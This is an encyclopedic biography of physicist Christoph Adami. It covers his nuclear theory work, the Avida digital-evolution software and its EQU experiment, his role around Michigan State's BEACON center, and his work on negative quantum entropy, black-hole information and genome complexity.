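# Christoph Adami: work in physics, digital evolution and evolved artificial intelligence

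## Education, posts and honours

Christoph Adami (born 1962) is a theoretical physicist who works mostly on evolution. He is a professor at Michigan State University in East Lansing. Biologists know him best for Avida, a program in which self-copying computer code mutates and competes. He has also worked on information in quantum mechanics and black holes, and at Michigan State he has evolved small artificial brains. On his website, *Evolution, Information & Artificial Life*, Adami describes the common subject of all this work as Darwinian evolution, from molecules and genomes up to brains and artificial systems, studied with information theory, computation and physics.

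Artificial life is the study of life-like processes in human-made software, machines or chemistry. Digital evolution is the evolution of computer programs through copying, mutation and selection. A digital organism is one such program, which copies itself with occasional errors inside a controlled software world. Fitness is how fast an organism or program reproduces compared with its competitors, or the score an experimenter uses instead.

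Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable takes its possible values with probabilities $p_i$, its entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a position in a DNA molecule where all four letters are equally likely has an entropy of two bits. Information is the drop in uncertainty about one thing that comes from knowing another: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$. Learning that the DNA position holds either A or G, with equal odds, provides one bit of information because it reduces the uncertainty from two bits to one.

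### Nuclear theory at Bonn and Stony Brook

Adami took a first degree in physics and mathematics at the University of Bonn in 1982. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates his next degree, the Diplom in theoretical physics (roughly a master's), to 1986 in the education list and 1988 in the honours list. The later date is almost certainly right, because his Diplom thesis has a 1988 report number and an older version of the *Curriculum Vitae*, from about 2020, gives 1988 in both places. The earlier date is probably when he left Bonn. In *Toward a fully relativistic theory of quantum information*, Adami (2011) recalls arriving in 1986 as a graduate student at Stony Brook University in New York State, where he joined Gerald Brown's nuclear theory group.

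Adami's Diplom thesis was on the Skyrme model, in which a proton or neutron is a stable knot in the field of pions, the light particles that transmit the nuclear force. He worked on a version in which a heavier particle, the omega meson, supplies the repulsion that keeps the knot from collapsing. His first two papers, both from 1988 and written with Brown's postdoc Ismail Zahed, concern models of the same family, so he seems to have finished his Bonn thesis in America.

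For his doctoral thesis, *Aspects of Matter Under Extreme Conditions* (1991), he moved on to matter that is very hot or very dense. In ordinary matter, quarks are confined inside protons and neutrons. At around two trillion degrees, they separate and form a plasma with gluons, the particles that bind them. The universe passed through that state in its first microseconds, and physicists now recreate it by colliding heavy nuclei. In 1992, Adami and Brown wrote about a question at the time, whether the change happens abruptly, like boiling, or gradually.

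The trouble with such questions is that quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks, is very hard to solve at the energies of ordinary particles. The force is so strong that the usual method, a series of ever smaller corrections, breaks down. QCD sum rules get round this by computing one quantity in two ways. The quantity is a correlation function $\Pi(Q^2)$, which describes how a disturbance with, say, the proton's charge and spin spreads from one point to another. At short distances (large $Q^2$) theorists can calculate it from quarks and gluons, with corrections for the condensates, the average strength of the quark and gluon fields in empty space. The same function is also a weighted sum over the real particles that the disturbance can create. Leaving out some technical subtractions,

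$$\Pi(Q^2) = \frac{1}{\pi}\int \frac{\operatorname{Im}\Pi(s)}{s+Q^2}\,ds ,$$

where $s$ is the squared mass of whatever comes out. The two expressions have to agree over some middle range of $Q^2$, and that requirement yields an estimate of the lightest particle's mass. Heat changes the condensates. With their values at a higher temperature, one can estimate how a particle's properties shift as matter approaches the transition. Adami and Zahed applied the method to protons and neutrons in 1992, after a paper with T. Hatsuda on low temperatures.

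In 1993, Adami published a 71-page review with Brown, *Matter Under Extreme Conditions*. The first nine papers in Adami's publication list are all on nuclear physics. The tenth, from 1994, is titled *On Modeling Life*.

### Caltech, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Claremont

Adami stayed with Brown for a postdoctoral year, then went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on a Fairchild Prize Fellowship from 1992 to 1995. He worked at the W. K. Kellogg Radiation Laboratory, with the nuclear theorist Steven Koonin as his adviser. After the Second World War, William Fowler and his colleagues at the laboratory had measured the nuclear reactions that power stars and build up the chemical elements, work for which Fowler shared the 1983 Nobel Prize in Physics.

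The laboratory was an unusual place for artificial life research, but between 1996 and 1999 Adami released preprints under its initials on molecular evolution, sandpile models and, with his student Charles Ofria, computer languages that can survive mutation. His one listed paper with Koonin, on a method for calculating systems of many interacting particles, appeared in 2001, long after he had left nuclear physics.

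In Adami's publication list, the artificial-life papers start in 1994 and the quantum papers, with the physicist Nicolas Cerf, in 1996, and for several years he worked on both. He gives a slightly different order in the 2011 essay, where he describes a shift from nuclear theory first to quantum information and then to theoretical biology.

In 1995 he turned down a fellowship at Los Alamos National Laboratory and became a senior research fellow in Caltech's programme in Computation and Neural Systems, a post he held until 2000. He taught in the programme for most of the following decade and also held a Burroughs-Wellcome fellowship in computational molecular biology from 1997 to 1999. The physics division of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported his evolution work by funding a project on "simple living systems", and Microsoft Research funded the work on computer languages.

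From 2000 to 2004 Adami worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA centre that Caltech manages, first as a research scientist and from 2001 as principal scientist. He remained affiliated with Caltech throughout. According to Michigan State University's *Dr. Christoph Adami*, his research at the laboratory concerned the foundations of quantum mechanics and quantum information theory. In 2001 he also won internal NASA funding to use digital organisms in planning the search for extraterrestrial life.

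In 2004 he became professor of applied life sciences at the Keck Graduate Institute in Claremont, California. He stayed until 2011 and chaired its faculty in 2009–2010.

### Michigan State and the BEACON Center

Adami came to Michigan State as a visiting professor in 2010 and has been a professor there since August 2011. He spent the 2018–2019 academic year as a visiting professor at Arizona State University. His main department is Microbiology, Genetics, and Immunology, and his post in Physics and Astronomy is probably a secondary appointment. He calls himself an adjunct professor of physics in his 2025 CV, which is more recent and more specific than the other sources. He wrote only "Professor" in an older version, and the university's page lists both departments under that title. His website still gave Michigan State as his address in November 2026.

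His latest grants fund a method of predicting what a gene or protein does from its sequence, and a search for new antimicrobial drugs that uses this method. Michigan State University's *Christoph Adami honored with Beal Outstanding Faculty Award* (2025) credits him with a patent on the method, but Adami himself lists an international patent application, published in February 2024, rather than a granted patent.

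The BEACON Center for the Study of Evolution in Action opened at Michigan State the same year Adami arrived as a visitor. BEACON stands for Bio/computational Evolution in Action Consortium. According to the NSF's *Studying Evolution in Action*, the center brings together biologists, computer scientists and engineers who watch evolution as it happens in living things and in software, and who also use it to design things such as car parts. Michigan State leads the center, and its partners are the University of Washington, the University of Idaho, the University of Texas at Austin and North Carolina A&T. The NSF promised $25 million over five years. The State News' *MSU awarded $25M grant to establish new science center* (2010) reported the award on 17 February 2010, with funding to start on 1 June. In 2015 the NSF renewed the grant for another five years, with $22.5 million according to the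 BEACON Center.

Neurotree's *Richard E. Lenski, Ph.D*, a listing of US research grants, has the engineer Erik Goodman as lead investigator on the BEACON grant, with Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, the philosopher Robert Pennock and the zoologist Kay Holekamp. Adami was not a grant holder, and the Keck Graduate Institute, where he worked while the others wrote the proposal, was not a partner institution. But Lenski said in the university's 2025 award notice that BEACON "would never have happened without Chris' essential contributions".

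Lenski (2020), in *2010: A BEACON Odyssey*, traces the BEACON centre back to a talk that Adami gave at Michigan State in 1994. Lenski, a microbiologist who has kept populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving in his laboratory since 1988, half expected a physicist who did not understand natural selection. Adami showed a population of self-copying programs whose fitness rose in sudden steps, which he compared to avalanches on a sandpile, where many grains land without effect before one more sets off a slide. Lenski had seen similar steps in his bacteria and thought there was a simpler cause. A helpful mutation begins in a single individual, and even if its carriers multiply exponentially, they are for a long time too few to affect the population's average fitness. Once they are common, the average jumps. By Lenski's account, Adami took the point well, and the two kept in touch.

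In 1998 Adami sent Lenski his textbook *Introduction to Artificial Life*, with Avida on a disc. Lenski read it in a weekend, reviewed it for *Science* and was soon running experiments with Adami and Ofria. In 1999 Lenski, Adami and the molecular evolutionist Margaret Riley won an NSF grant to study evolution in bacteria and software side by side, which Lenski calls "a sort of dry run for BEACON". Ofria moved to Michigan State that August. A first bid for a full centre failed in 2003. In 2005 Lenski brought Ofria and Adami into a mathematical biology project funded by the Pentagon's research agency, and he says that money kept the effort going. When the NSF called for proposals again in 2008, Goodman led the bid. By his count, it was one of 450 initial bids and one of 12 to reach a site visit.

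The award-day tribute may overstate Adami's role, but Lenski wrote the 2020 chapter in honour of Goodman and had no reason to inflate Adami's share there. Together, the two sources give fairly strong evidence that Adami supplied much of what BEACON's founders built on, including the software project, the early joint research and one of the founders, Ofria, but did not found or run the centre himself. The dates suggest that the centre helped draw him to Michigan, although neither he nor Lenski gives a reason for the move.

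After that he was an ordinary member of BEACON. *Evolution in Action* (Banzhaf, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) identifies him as a member in its list of contributors, and the only BEACON grant in his CV is for a project on the evolution of cooperation from 2020 to 2021. He presented the idea behind the project at the centre's 2020 meeting. According to the summary in the *Congress program*, cooperation evolves when an organism has enough information to make sacrifices for those likely to reciprocate.

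### Honours

| Year | Honour | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | NASA Exceptional Achievement Medal | None in his CV; he was then principal scientist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| 2011 | Fellow, American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | None in his CV |
| 2017 | Fellow, American Physical Society | New methods for studying evolution by digital experiment; use of information theory to understand biological systems |
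| 2019 | Lifetime Achievement Award, International Society for Artificial Life | None in his CV |
| 2025 | William J. Beal Outstanding Faculty Award, Michigan State University | Sustained excellence in research, teaching and outreach |

The American Physical Society fellowship is the most informative of these honours. MSUToday's *MSU professor named American Physical Society Fellow* (2017) quotes the citation and adds that the society's Division of Biological Physics nominated him. The society honoured him for his work on evolution, and the citation does not mention his work on nuclear theory or quantum information.

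Michigan State announced Adami's AAAS fellowship in December 2011, and both he and the university use that year. Some biographies give 2012, probably because the association holds the ceremony the following February. For the Beal award, 2025 is the better date, since MSUToday's *MSU to recognize faculty and staff during April 7 All-University Awards ceremony* (2025) lists him among that year's ten recipients. Adami gives 2024, possibly because he was counting by the academic year.

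## Avida: evolving computer programs

### From Tierra to Avida

Adami's fellowship at Caltech left him free to choose a subject. In *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill 2003), he says that nobody would check on him for three years and that he was to "just sit there and think of something". He came across Tierra, a program by the ecologist Tom Ray in which short pieces of computer code copied themselves, mutated and competed for memory. "Without his work, mine wouldn't have existed", Adami said of Ray.

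Tierra was the first such system to work. Ofria and Wilke's *Avida* describes a 1990 attempt by Steen Rasmussen, Core World, in which programs copied themselves imperfectly inside a shared memory. They soon copied code into one another until none could reproduce. For Tierra, Ray, then at the University of Delaware, let a program write only to memory it had reserved, and had the oldest programs die when memory filled up. He started with a program of 80 instructions, and its descendants shrank because shorter programs take less time to copy. Some lost essential parts of their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. The hosts then evolved to evade these parasites.

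Ray gave his programs no task because he thought natural selection was more creative than any goal an experimenter might choose. A program in Tierra could gain an advantage only by reproducing better. Adami wanted to see whether programs could also evolve solutions to mathematical problems. In 1992 he altered Tierra so that a program received extra processor time if it read two numbers and output their sum. If the extra time exceeded the time needed for the addition, the program had more time to copy itself and reproduced faster than its competitors. The method worked for simple tasks, but Tierra was poorly suited to such experiments. In the summer of 1993 two undergraduates, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown, joined Adami to write a replacement, Avida. According to Smith (2016), the name is a Spanish abbreviation of "artificial life".

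The team would leave the program running overnight and find "weird things" in the morning, which sometimes came from a bug rather than from evolution. Adami told O'Neill that the hard part of the next five years was getting to know the system well enough to tell the difference.

Sources disagree about who deserves credit for Avida. Michigan State University credits Adami with designing it on his page, but names Ofria as its developer in *Charles Ofria*. Ofria calls himself its architect in *Dr. Charles Ofria*. Adami and Brown did not list Ofria as an author of the first paper on the system, *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (1994), but thanked him for "collaboration in the design". Ofria and Wilke name Adami, Brown and Ofria, which is the fairest account of the first version. Adami started the project and had already tried the reward scheme in Tierra, but he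 did not design Avida alone. Ofria later rebuilt the software and has led its development for most of its history.

Ofria was an undergraduate at Stony Brook, Adami's old university, when he joined. He became Adami's first doctoral student, finished in 1999, and spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher in microbial ecology at Michigan State before joining its faculty in 2002. He was deputy director of the BEACON Center in 2017 and now directs both the centre and the laboratory that maintains Avida.

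### How Avida works

An Avida genome is a list of instructions, usually drawn from a set of 26. Every instruction is legal in every position, so a mutation can make a program useless but not syntactically invalid. Avida follows Tierra in marking the destination of a jump with a short pattern of do-nothing instructions, which the processor finds by searching for its complement. Inserting an instruction earlier in the program therefore doesn't send the jump to the wrong place, as it would in the many computer languages where jumps go to numbered addresses.

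Each organism has its own virtual processor, with three registers that each hold one 32-bit number, two stacks for storing more numbers, and channels for input and output. The processor works through the genome and returns to the start when it reaches the end. To reproduce, an organism reserves memory for a child, copies its genome into that memory one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy. The copy command sometimes writes a random instruction instead of the right one, at a rate the experimenter chooses. Further mutations insert or delete instructions when the organism divides.

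Organisms live on a two-dimensional grid, one per cell. A newborn takes a cell next to its parent's, or the parent's own, and any organism already there dies. Space is therefore always scarce, and a lineage persists only by reproducing at least as fast as its neighbours.

Speed depends partly on rewards. If an organism reads numbers and puts out the correct answer to a computation that the experimenter has chosen to reward, its processor runs faster relative to the others. In the version that Ofria and Wilke describe, the change takes effect only after the organism divides, and parent and child both benefit. Avida checks the output and ignores how the organism arrived at it. In the set-up of the best-known experiment, fitness was

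$$w = \frac{L \times M}{G},$$

where $L$ is the length of the genome, $M$ is the product of all rewards earned, and $G$ is the number of instructions the organism executes to produce one offspring. Including $L$ offsets the advantage that made Tierra's programs shrink. An organism with 50 instructions that takes 189 steps to reproduce and earns no rewards has a fitness of about 0.26. A reward of 2 doubles it.

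Adami told O'Neill that rewards were the most important difference between Avida and Tierra, although he had added them to Tierra himself before Avida existed. Avida's grid, however, was new. In Tierra a successful program could displace the oldest program anywhere in memory, so a good mutation quickly spread through the whole population and eliminated the alternatives. This long-range interaction also made it hard to split a large run across several processors. Avida also recorded far more of what happened, and an experimenter could change the instruction set or even the structure of the virtual processor.

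Adami and Brown tested the effect of the grid by measuring how long genotypes (groups of organisms with identical genomes) survived. In both Tierra and Avida, the number of genotypes with lifetime $\tau$ fell off roughly as $\tau^{-D}$, up to a cut-off. They found $D$ to be at least 1.6 in Tierra and about 1.14 in Avida, so a larger share of Avida's genotypes lasted a long time. They attributed this to the slower spread of successful mutations across a grid. That is plausible, but the two programs also differed in other ways, including the number of organisms a genotype needed before the software recorded it.

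By default, Avida's organisms cannot read or write one another's code, so parasites like those in Tierra do not appear unless the experimenter allows them.

### Evolving addition, and a year with Microsoft

The first task was addition. Adami and Brown began with organisms that could only copy themselves, and let each run an average of 30 instructions per turn. An organism earned 7 extra instructions for each number it read or wrote, 30 for repeating the last number it had read, and 100 for outputting the sum of two numbers, each up to three times. The smaller bonuses rewarded steps toward addition, since no program can add two numbers without first reading them.

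They varied the mutation rate in about 600 runs on grids of 400 and 1,600 cells. Low rates made evolution slow, and very high rates corrupted genomes faster than organisms could pass them on. At rates in between, populations regularly evolved the ability to add, and the larger populations did so over a wider range of rates. Near the upper limit, genomes tended to shrink before evolving this ability, which gave mutations less to hit. The 1994 paper already reports the addition experiments, although Zimmer (2005) places them in the late 1990s in his *Discover* magazine article. Adami told Zimmer that some of the evolved methods were obvious and others "seemed completely insane".

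Microsoft was interested in programs that wrote themselves and survived random changes to their code. The company expected software to grow until, in 20 to 50 years, it hit what Adami called a "complexity wall", with so many errors that nobody could use it. Adami proposed evolving programs instead of writing them. He told O'Neill that the human genome was a piece of software with 3 billion lines, assembled from all sorts of sources, that did not crash despite its bugs. It was robust, he said, because it had evolved. The comparison is loose, because some genetic errors kill. Natural selection also reached the working version by discarding enormous numbers of failures, which a software company could do only in a simulation.

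Lloyd (1999), in the CNN story *Sturdy Digital Bugs Capture Microsoft's Attention*, puts the company's seed money at $50,000. Dennis Adler, who had worked on Microsoft's relations with universities, told CNN that random changes to Excel's instructions would not turn out well, whereas Avida's organisms tended to survive them. The Caltech group spent a year, in 1997–1998, studying what makes one computer language easier to evolve than another. Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002), in *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, later compared how fast populations evolved with languages of different sizes and with different ways of marking and finding places in the genome. The collaboration's work was basic research, and Microsoft became interested in more direct applications. Adami wanted to keep studying the principles of evolution, so the collaboration ended without having produced a method for evolving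 commercial software.

Adami's first joint paper with Lenski, published in *Nature* in August 1999, also examined robustness. According to Caltech's *Researchers mutate digital organisms*, its main results were that digital organisms respond to mutations much as bacteria, fungi and fruit flies do, and that complex ones withstand them better than simple ones. Lenski had earlier found that harmful mutations in bacteria do not systematically make each other worse, contrary to an influential theory, and the experiments with digital organisms produced the same result.

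### The evolution of EQU

Darwin argued that an organ as complex as the eye must have evolved through many simpler stages, some of which served other purposes. Biologists have good evidence for this, but most of the intermediate forms are extinct. Avida can record every intermediate form. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami (2003) used it to follow the evolution of a complex function, starting with organisms that could only reproduce.

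The function was EQU, short for "equals". It compares two strings of binary digits and puts out a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ, so that 0011 and 0101 give 1001. In Avida the strings have 32 digits and every digit must be right. The only logical operation among the 26 instructions is *nand* ("not and"), which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. Everything else has to come from combinations of it. EQU needs at least five:

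$$a = X \text{ nand } Y,\quad b = X \text{ nand } a,\quad c = Y \text{ nand } a,\quad d = b \text{ nand } c,\quad \text{EQU} = d \text{ nand } d .$$

The fourth line, $d$, computes XOR, which is itself a useful function and marks the places where the strings differ. An organism must also read the inputs, move them between registers and output the result. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions, and it could not reproduce.

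An organism could earn a reward once in its life for each of nine functions. Each reward was a factor of $2^n$, where $n$ is the smallest number of *nand* operations the function requires.

| Functions | Fewest *nand* operations | Reward factor |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, A OR NOT B | 2 | 4 |
| OR, A AND NOT B | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The factors multiply, so an organism that performed all nine functions received $2^{25}$ (about 33 million) times as much processor time as one of equal length that performed none.

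Each of 50 populations began with 3,600 copies of the same ancestor and stayed at that size. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 were filler. No single mutation could give it even the simplest of the nine functions. At the chosen error rates, it made on average 0.225 mutations each time it reproduced. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

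EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In a second set of 50, where only EQU was rewarded, it never evolved, even though those populations produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The researchers also withdrew the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, in all 36 possible ways, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every one of these regimes, so although evolution needed some simpler functions as stepping stones, no particular one was essential. Overall, EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when every function was rewarded, a difference that could be due to chance.

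The paper follows one successful population in detail. The most common genotype at the end of the run was 344 mutational steps from the ancestor, and EQU first appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3 per cent and may have spread only because a helpful mutation followed soon after. Two cut fitness by more than half. One of these disrupted copying, and the next mutation made up for it.

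The other came at step 110 and destroyed NAND, one of the two easiest functions. Only two organisms ever had this damaged genotype. In a child of one of them, the next mutation, at step 111, produced EQU. It also broke AND, but the reward of 32 for EQU outweighed the loss of the reward of 4 for AND. To find out whether the damage to NAND was a coincidence, the researchers took the first organism that could perform EQU and reversed the mutation from step 110. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so the harmful mutation had been necessary for the new function, at least in that genome.

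This first EQU program had 60 instructions. Replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. A single mutation had completed EQU, but nearly all its parts were already present and used for other functions.

The other 22 populations took very different routes, and EQU first appeared anywhere from 51 to 721 steps from the ancestor. The harmful step in the first lineage was not unique, since the mutation just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 populations, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

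### The dispute over digital evolution

The researchers expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the functions from which EQU could be built. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good answer to the claim that selection cannot build a complex function even when intermediates are useful. It does not establish how often nature provides such a convenient series of intermediates, because the researchers chose which functions to reward and gave larger rewards for harder ones. Lenski told O'Neill that selection can produce complex features "provided that the environment also favours some (but not all) transitional forms".

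Creationists took more interest in the paper than its authors had expected, and many wrote to them. Supporters of intelligent design hold that an "irreducibly complex" system, one that fails when any part is missing, cannot have evolved step by step. EQU is such a system by their own test. "What we show is that there are irreducibly complex things and they can evolve", Adami told Zimmer. Creationists repeatedly downloaded Avida to look for a fatal flaw but found only minor glitches, according to Ofria. The experiment refutes the general argument by providing a counterexample, but it cannot show how any particular organ evolved.

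Some biologists had a different doubt. The geneticist Francisco Ayala told O'Neill that "Computers can give you only what you put in", whereas an experiment with living things isolates a piece of reality. He was right that the experimenters chose the rewards, and Adami and Brown had conceded in 1994 that having so few restricts the kinds of solution that can evolve. But nobody put in the 23 different EQU programs or decided in advance which mutations would help or harm. Avida determines a mutation's effect on fitness by running the mutated program, whereas other simulations of evolution usually assign that effect.

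Ray recalled an eminent British biologist who dismissed the field by saying "It's just not biology". Ray thought such critics mistook digital evolution for a model of life on Earth, when he had meant it as another instance of life. Lenski regards Avida as both, because its populations really do evolve and also serve as a model for testing general principles. Adami defends Avida by arguing that many predictions of evolutionary theory do not depend on biochemistry. Avida has no equivalent of the steps by which a cell turns DNA into protein, for example, and goes "right from sequence to function". John Maynard Smith, another eminent British biologist, was more sympathetic. He pointed out that all known life shares one ancestry, so anyone who wants generalisations about evolution must look at artificial systems.

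An experiment on mutation rates gives some support to Adami's defence. Theory predicts that when mutations are very frequent, as in many viruses, selection favours genomes whose mutant offspring still work well, even if those genomes reproduce more slowly. Claus Wilke, Adami and others took 40 strains of digital organisms and let each evolve further at both a low and a high mutation rate. Most strains evolved at the high rate copied themselves more slowly than their low-rate counterparts. They lost to those counterparts when mutations were rare but won when mutations were frequent enough. The team called this "survival of the flattest", because the winners at high mutation rates sat on a low, broad peak of fitness instead of a tall, narrow one. The result holds for organisms with no chemistry, but virologists would have to determine whether it matters for a given virus.

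Paul Rainey, who studies evolution in bacteria, made the most substantial objection. He told O'Neill that the organisms in his cultures interact with one another and with a changing environment, and said, "None of that complexity is really captured in Avida". This was largely true at the time. Avida's rewards never ran out, so every organism faced the same conditions and one type eventually took over. Adami replied that his group was already adding separate resources that populations could adapt to independently.

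In those later experiments, nine resources flowed into the world at a fixed rate, one for each function, and organisms used them up. The more organisms relied on a resource, the less each got from it, so those that performed other functions had an advantage. Ofria and Wilke report 30 such runs with populations of 2,500. Some ended with nine specialists, some with a couple of generalists, and some with a mixture. These communities persisted after the researchers switched off mutation, and a common type could invade again if they removed it. When they varied the supply over six orders of magnitude, several types coexisted at intermediate levels, but only one remained at either extreme. Ecologists have found a similar pattern in grasslands and Arctic tundra.

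Ofria then repeated the EQU experiment with limited resources. Zimmer reports that every population evolved EQU, in about a fifth of the time. Ofria guessed that having several coexisting species gave evolution more starting points. The result is evidence against the idea that EQU evolved only because the original world was simple. It only partly answers Rainey, because the organisms still affected one another mainly by competing for space and resources, and the experimenters chose those resources.

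## Information theory in quantum physics and biology

The EQU experiment followed a single function, but biologists also want to compare the complexity of whole genomes. Adami measures this complexity with entropy. In the 1990s he and Nicolas Cerf, a colleague at Caltech, used entropy to study pairs of quantum particles. They later defined the measure of genome complexity that Adami tested in Avida.

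Both lines of work use conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about $X$ for someone who knows $Y$:

$$H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) - H(Y),$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the uncertainty about the pair. Putting this into the earlier definition of information gives a symmetrical form, the amount that $X$ and $Y$ share:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

Suppose two coins always land the same way up. Each has an entropy of one bit, and so does the pair. Seeing one coin shows how the other landed, so the conditional entropy is zero and the coins share one bit of information. For everyday objects like these, conditional entropy is never negative, because a pair cannot have less entropy than either of its members.

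### Negative entropy

Quantum particles break this rule. Physicists describe a quantum system with a density matrix $\rho$, an array of numbers from which they can calculate the odds of every measurement result. Its entropy, named after John von Neumann, is

$$S(\rho) = -\operatorname{Tr}(\rho \log_2 \rho) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i .$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix. Like probabilities, they are never negative and add up to 1. When a system is in an exactly specified state, called a pure state, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero.

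Two qubits (particles with two distinguishable states, 0 and 1) can be in the maximally entangled state $(|01\rangle - |10\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. This expression specifies the pair completely, so the joint entropy is 0. Each particle alone gives 0 or 1 at random when measured, so its entropy is 1 bit. The conditional entropy of one particle given the other is therefore $0 - 1 = -1$ bit. The particles share $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$ bits, twice the maximum for two coins.

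| Pair of qubits, each with 1 bit of entropy | Joint entropy | Conditional entropy | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Perfectly correlated, as with the coins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximally entangled | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Physicists already knew that an entangled pair of particles can have less entropy than either particle alone, so subtracting one particle's entropy from the pair's gives a negative number. In *Negative entropy and information in quantum mechanics* (1995; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 1997), Cerf and Adami proposed treating this number as a genuine conditional entropy. They constructed a quantum counterpart of conditional probability. An ordinary conditional probability never exceeds 1, so its negative logarithm is never below zero, but the eigenvalues of the quantum version can exceed 1, which allows negative entropy.

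An eigenvalue above 1 is also a sign of entanglement. Cerf and Adami tested this on a mixture of maximally entangled pairs (a fraction $x$) and random noise (a fraction $1-x$). The largest eigenvalue is $(1+3x)/2$, which exceeds 1 when $x > 1/3$, exactly the range in which such mixtures are entangled. The conditional entropy is negative only above about $x = 0.75$, so it does not detect weaker entanglement.

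They then used the negative bit to account for the information in quantum teleportation. A sender and a receiver each hold one particle of an entangled pair. The sender measures an unknown qubit together with her particle and sends the result to the receiver as two ordinary bits, which specify which of four operations will turn his particle into a copy of the original qubit. In Cerf and Adami's account, the receiver's particle contributes the −1 that reconciles the two bits sent with the one qubit received. They called such a particle an "anti-qubit", by analogy with antimatter, and described it as formally equivalent to a qubit travelling backwards in time. It cannot be used to send a message faster than light, because the receiver can do nothing with it until the two bits arrive.

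In *Quantum Information Theory of Entanglement and Measurement*, Cerf and Adami applied the same framework to measurement, without the usual assumption that a particle's wave function collapses. In their account, measurement entangles the particle with the instrument. The whole system can keep an entropy of zero while the part an observer reads has positive entropy, so the result appears random.

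The arithmetic was sound, but it was unclear what use a negative amount of uncertainty could have. Horodecki, Oppenheim and Winter (2005), in *Quantum information can be negative*, found an answer by asking how much a sender, Alice, must transmit so that a receiver, Bob, has the whole of a state they share. In the classical version, Alice must send $H(X|Y)$ bits, the part that Bob cannot work out from what he already has. In the quantum version, which they called state merging, Alice can send as many classical messages as she likes, and only the qubits are counted. Over many copies of the state, she must send $S(A|B)$ qubits per copy.

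If Bob has nothing and Alice holds a completely unknown qubit, she must send him one qubit. If their particles are correlated like the coins, she needs to send none, and ordinary messages are enough. For a maximally entangled pair, the number is −1. Bob knows what state the pair is in, so he can prepare an identical pair himself, and he and Alice can use the original later to teleport one qubit. A negative conditional entropy therefore measures how much quantum communication they can carry out in the future. *Quantum state merging and negative information* (2005) gives the full proofs. The result vindicates the quantity Cerf and Adami championed, but it needs no anti-qubits and nothing that travels backwards in time.

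### Black holes

Adami has also used shared information to argue that black holes do not destroy what falls into them. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that a black hole gives off heat radiation and slowly evaporates, apparently destroying all record of what fell in. Adami (2025), in *Paradox No More*, says Hawking overlooked stimulated emission, the process behind lasers, in which an arriving particle triggers the release of a near-copy. If $m$ particles fall into a perfectly absorbing hole, the average number that come out is proportional to $m + 1$, where the 1 is Hawking's radiation and the $m$ comes from the copies. Jacob Bekenstein and Amnon Meisels worked out this effect in 1977. In *Classical information transmission capacity of quantum black holes* (2014), Adami and Greg Ver Steeg calculated how much information a sender's particles can share with the radiation outside. The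 amount is always above zero, so a sender who builds in enough redundancy can in principle get a message past the hole without error. The physicist Paul Davies said in MSUToday's *Plugging the Hole in Hawking’s Black Hole Theory* (2014) that Adami had "correctly identified the solution". Marcelo Schiffer had argued in 1993 that the heat radiation would drown out the copies at most frequencies, an objection that the capacity calculation was meant to answer. *The Black Hole information problem* (2017), a review of the field, holds that conventional physics makes Hawking's radiation fundamentally different from the glow of a star or burning wood, whereas Adami's argument treats the hole much like any other hot body. Adami (2023), in *Stimulated Emission of Radiation and the Black Hole Information Problem*, acknowledges that a second problem gets most of the attention. A hole that formed from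 a pure state, which has zero entropy, should leave behind radiation with zero entropy, and stimulated emission does not ensure that. *Recovery of information from black hole radiation by considering stimulated emission* had drawn the same distinction in the 1990s. Adami's own model of evaporation does end in a pure state, but it covers at most 50 quanta and relies on an interaction borrowed from laser optics, which he calls speculative. His announcement in 2014 that "physics is not in crisis any more" therefore went too far. Nobody has yet detected either kind of radiation from a real black hole.

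### Measuring the complexity of a genome

Length is a poor guide to a genome's complexity, because much DNA has no known function and some simple organisms have very long genomes. Adami and Cerf proposed counting only the part of the genome that holds information about the organism's environment, and called the result physical complexity. This measure depends on the environment. The bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides*, which causes a lung disease, has a physical complexity of somewhat under a million DNA letters in the nasal passages and almost none elsewhere, because it cannot survive there.

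A single genome does not reveal which of its sites matter, but a population does. Where a change would be fatal, selection removes the mutants and every survivor has the same letter. Where a change makes no difference, mutations pile up until all letters are equally common. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, therefore defined the complexity of a genome with $\ell$ sites as

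$$C = \ell - \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} H(i),$$

where $H(i)$ is the entropy of site $i$ across the population. They took logarithms to the base of the alphabet's size, so that a completely random site has an entropy of 1. For DNA in bits, the maximum is 2 per site and the formula becomes $C = 2\ell - \sum_i H(i)$.

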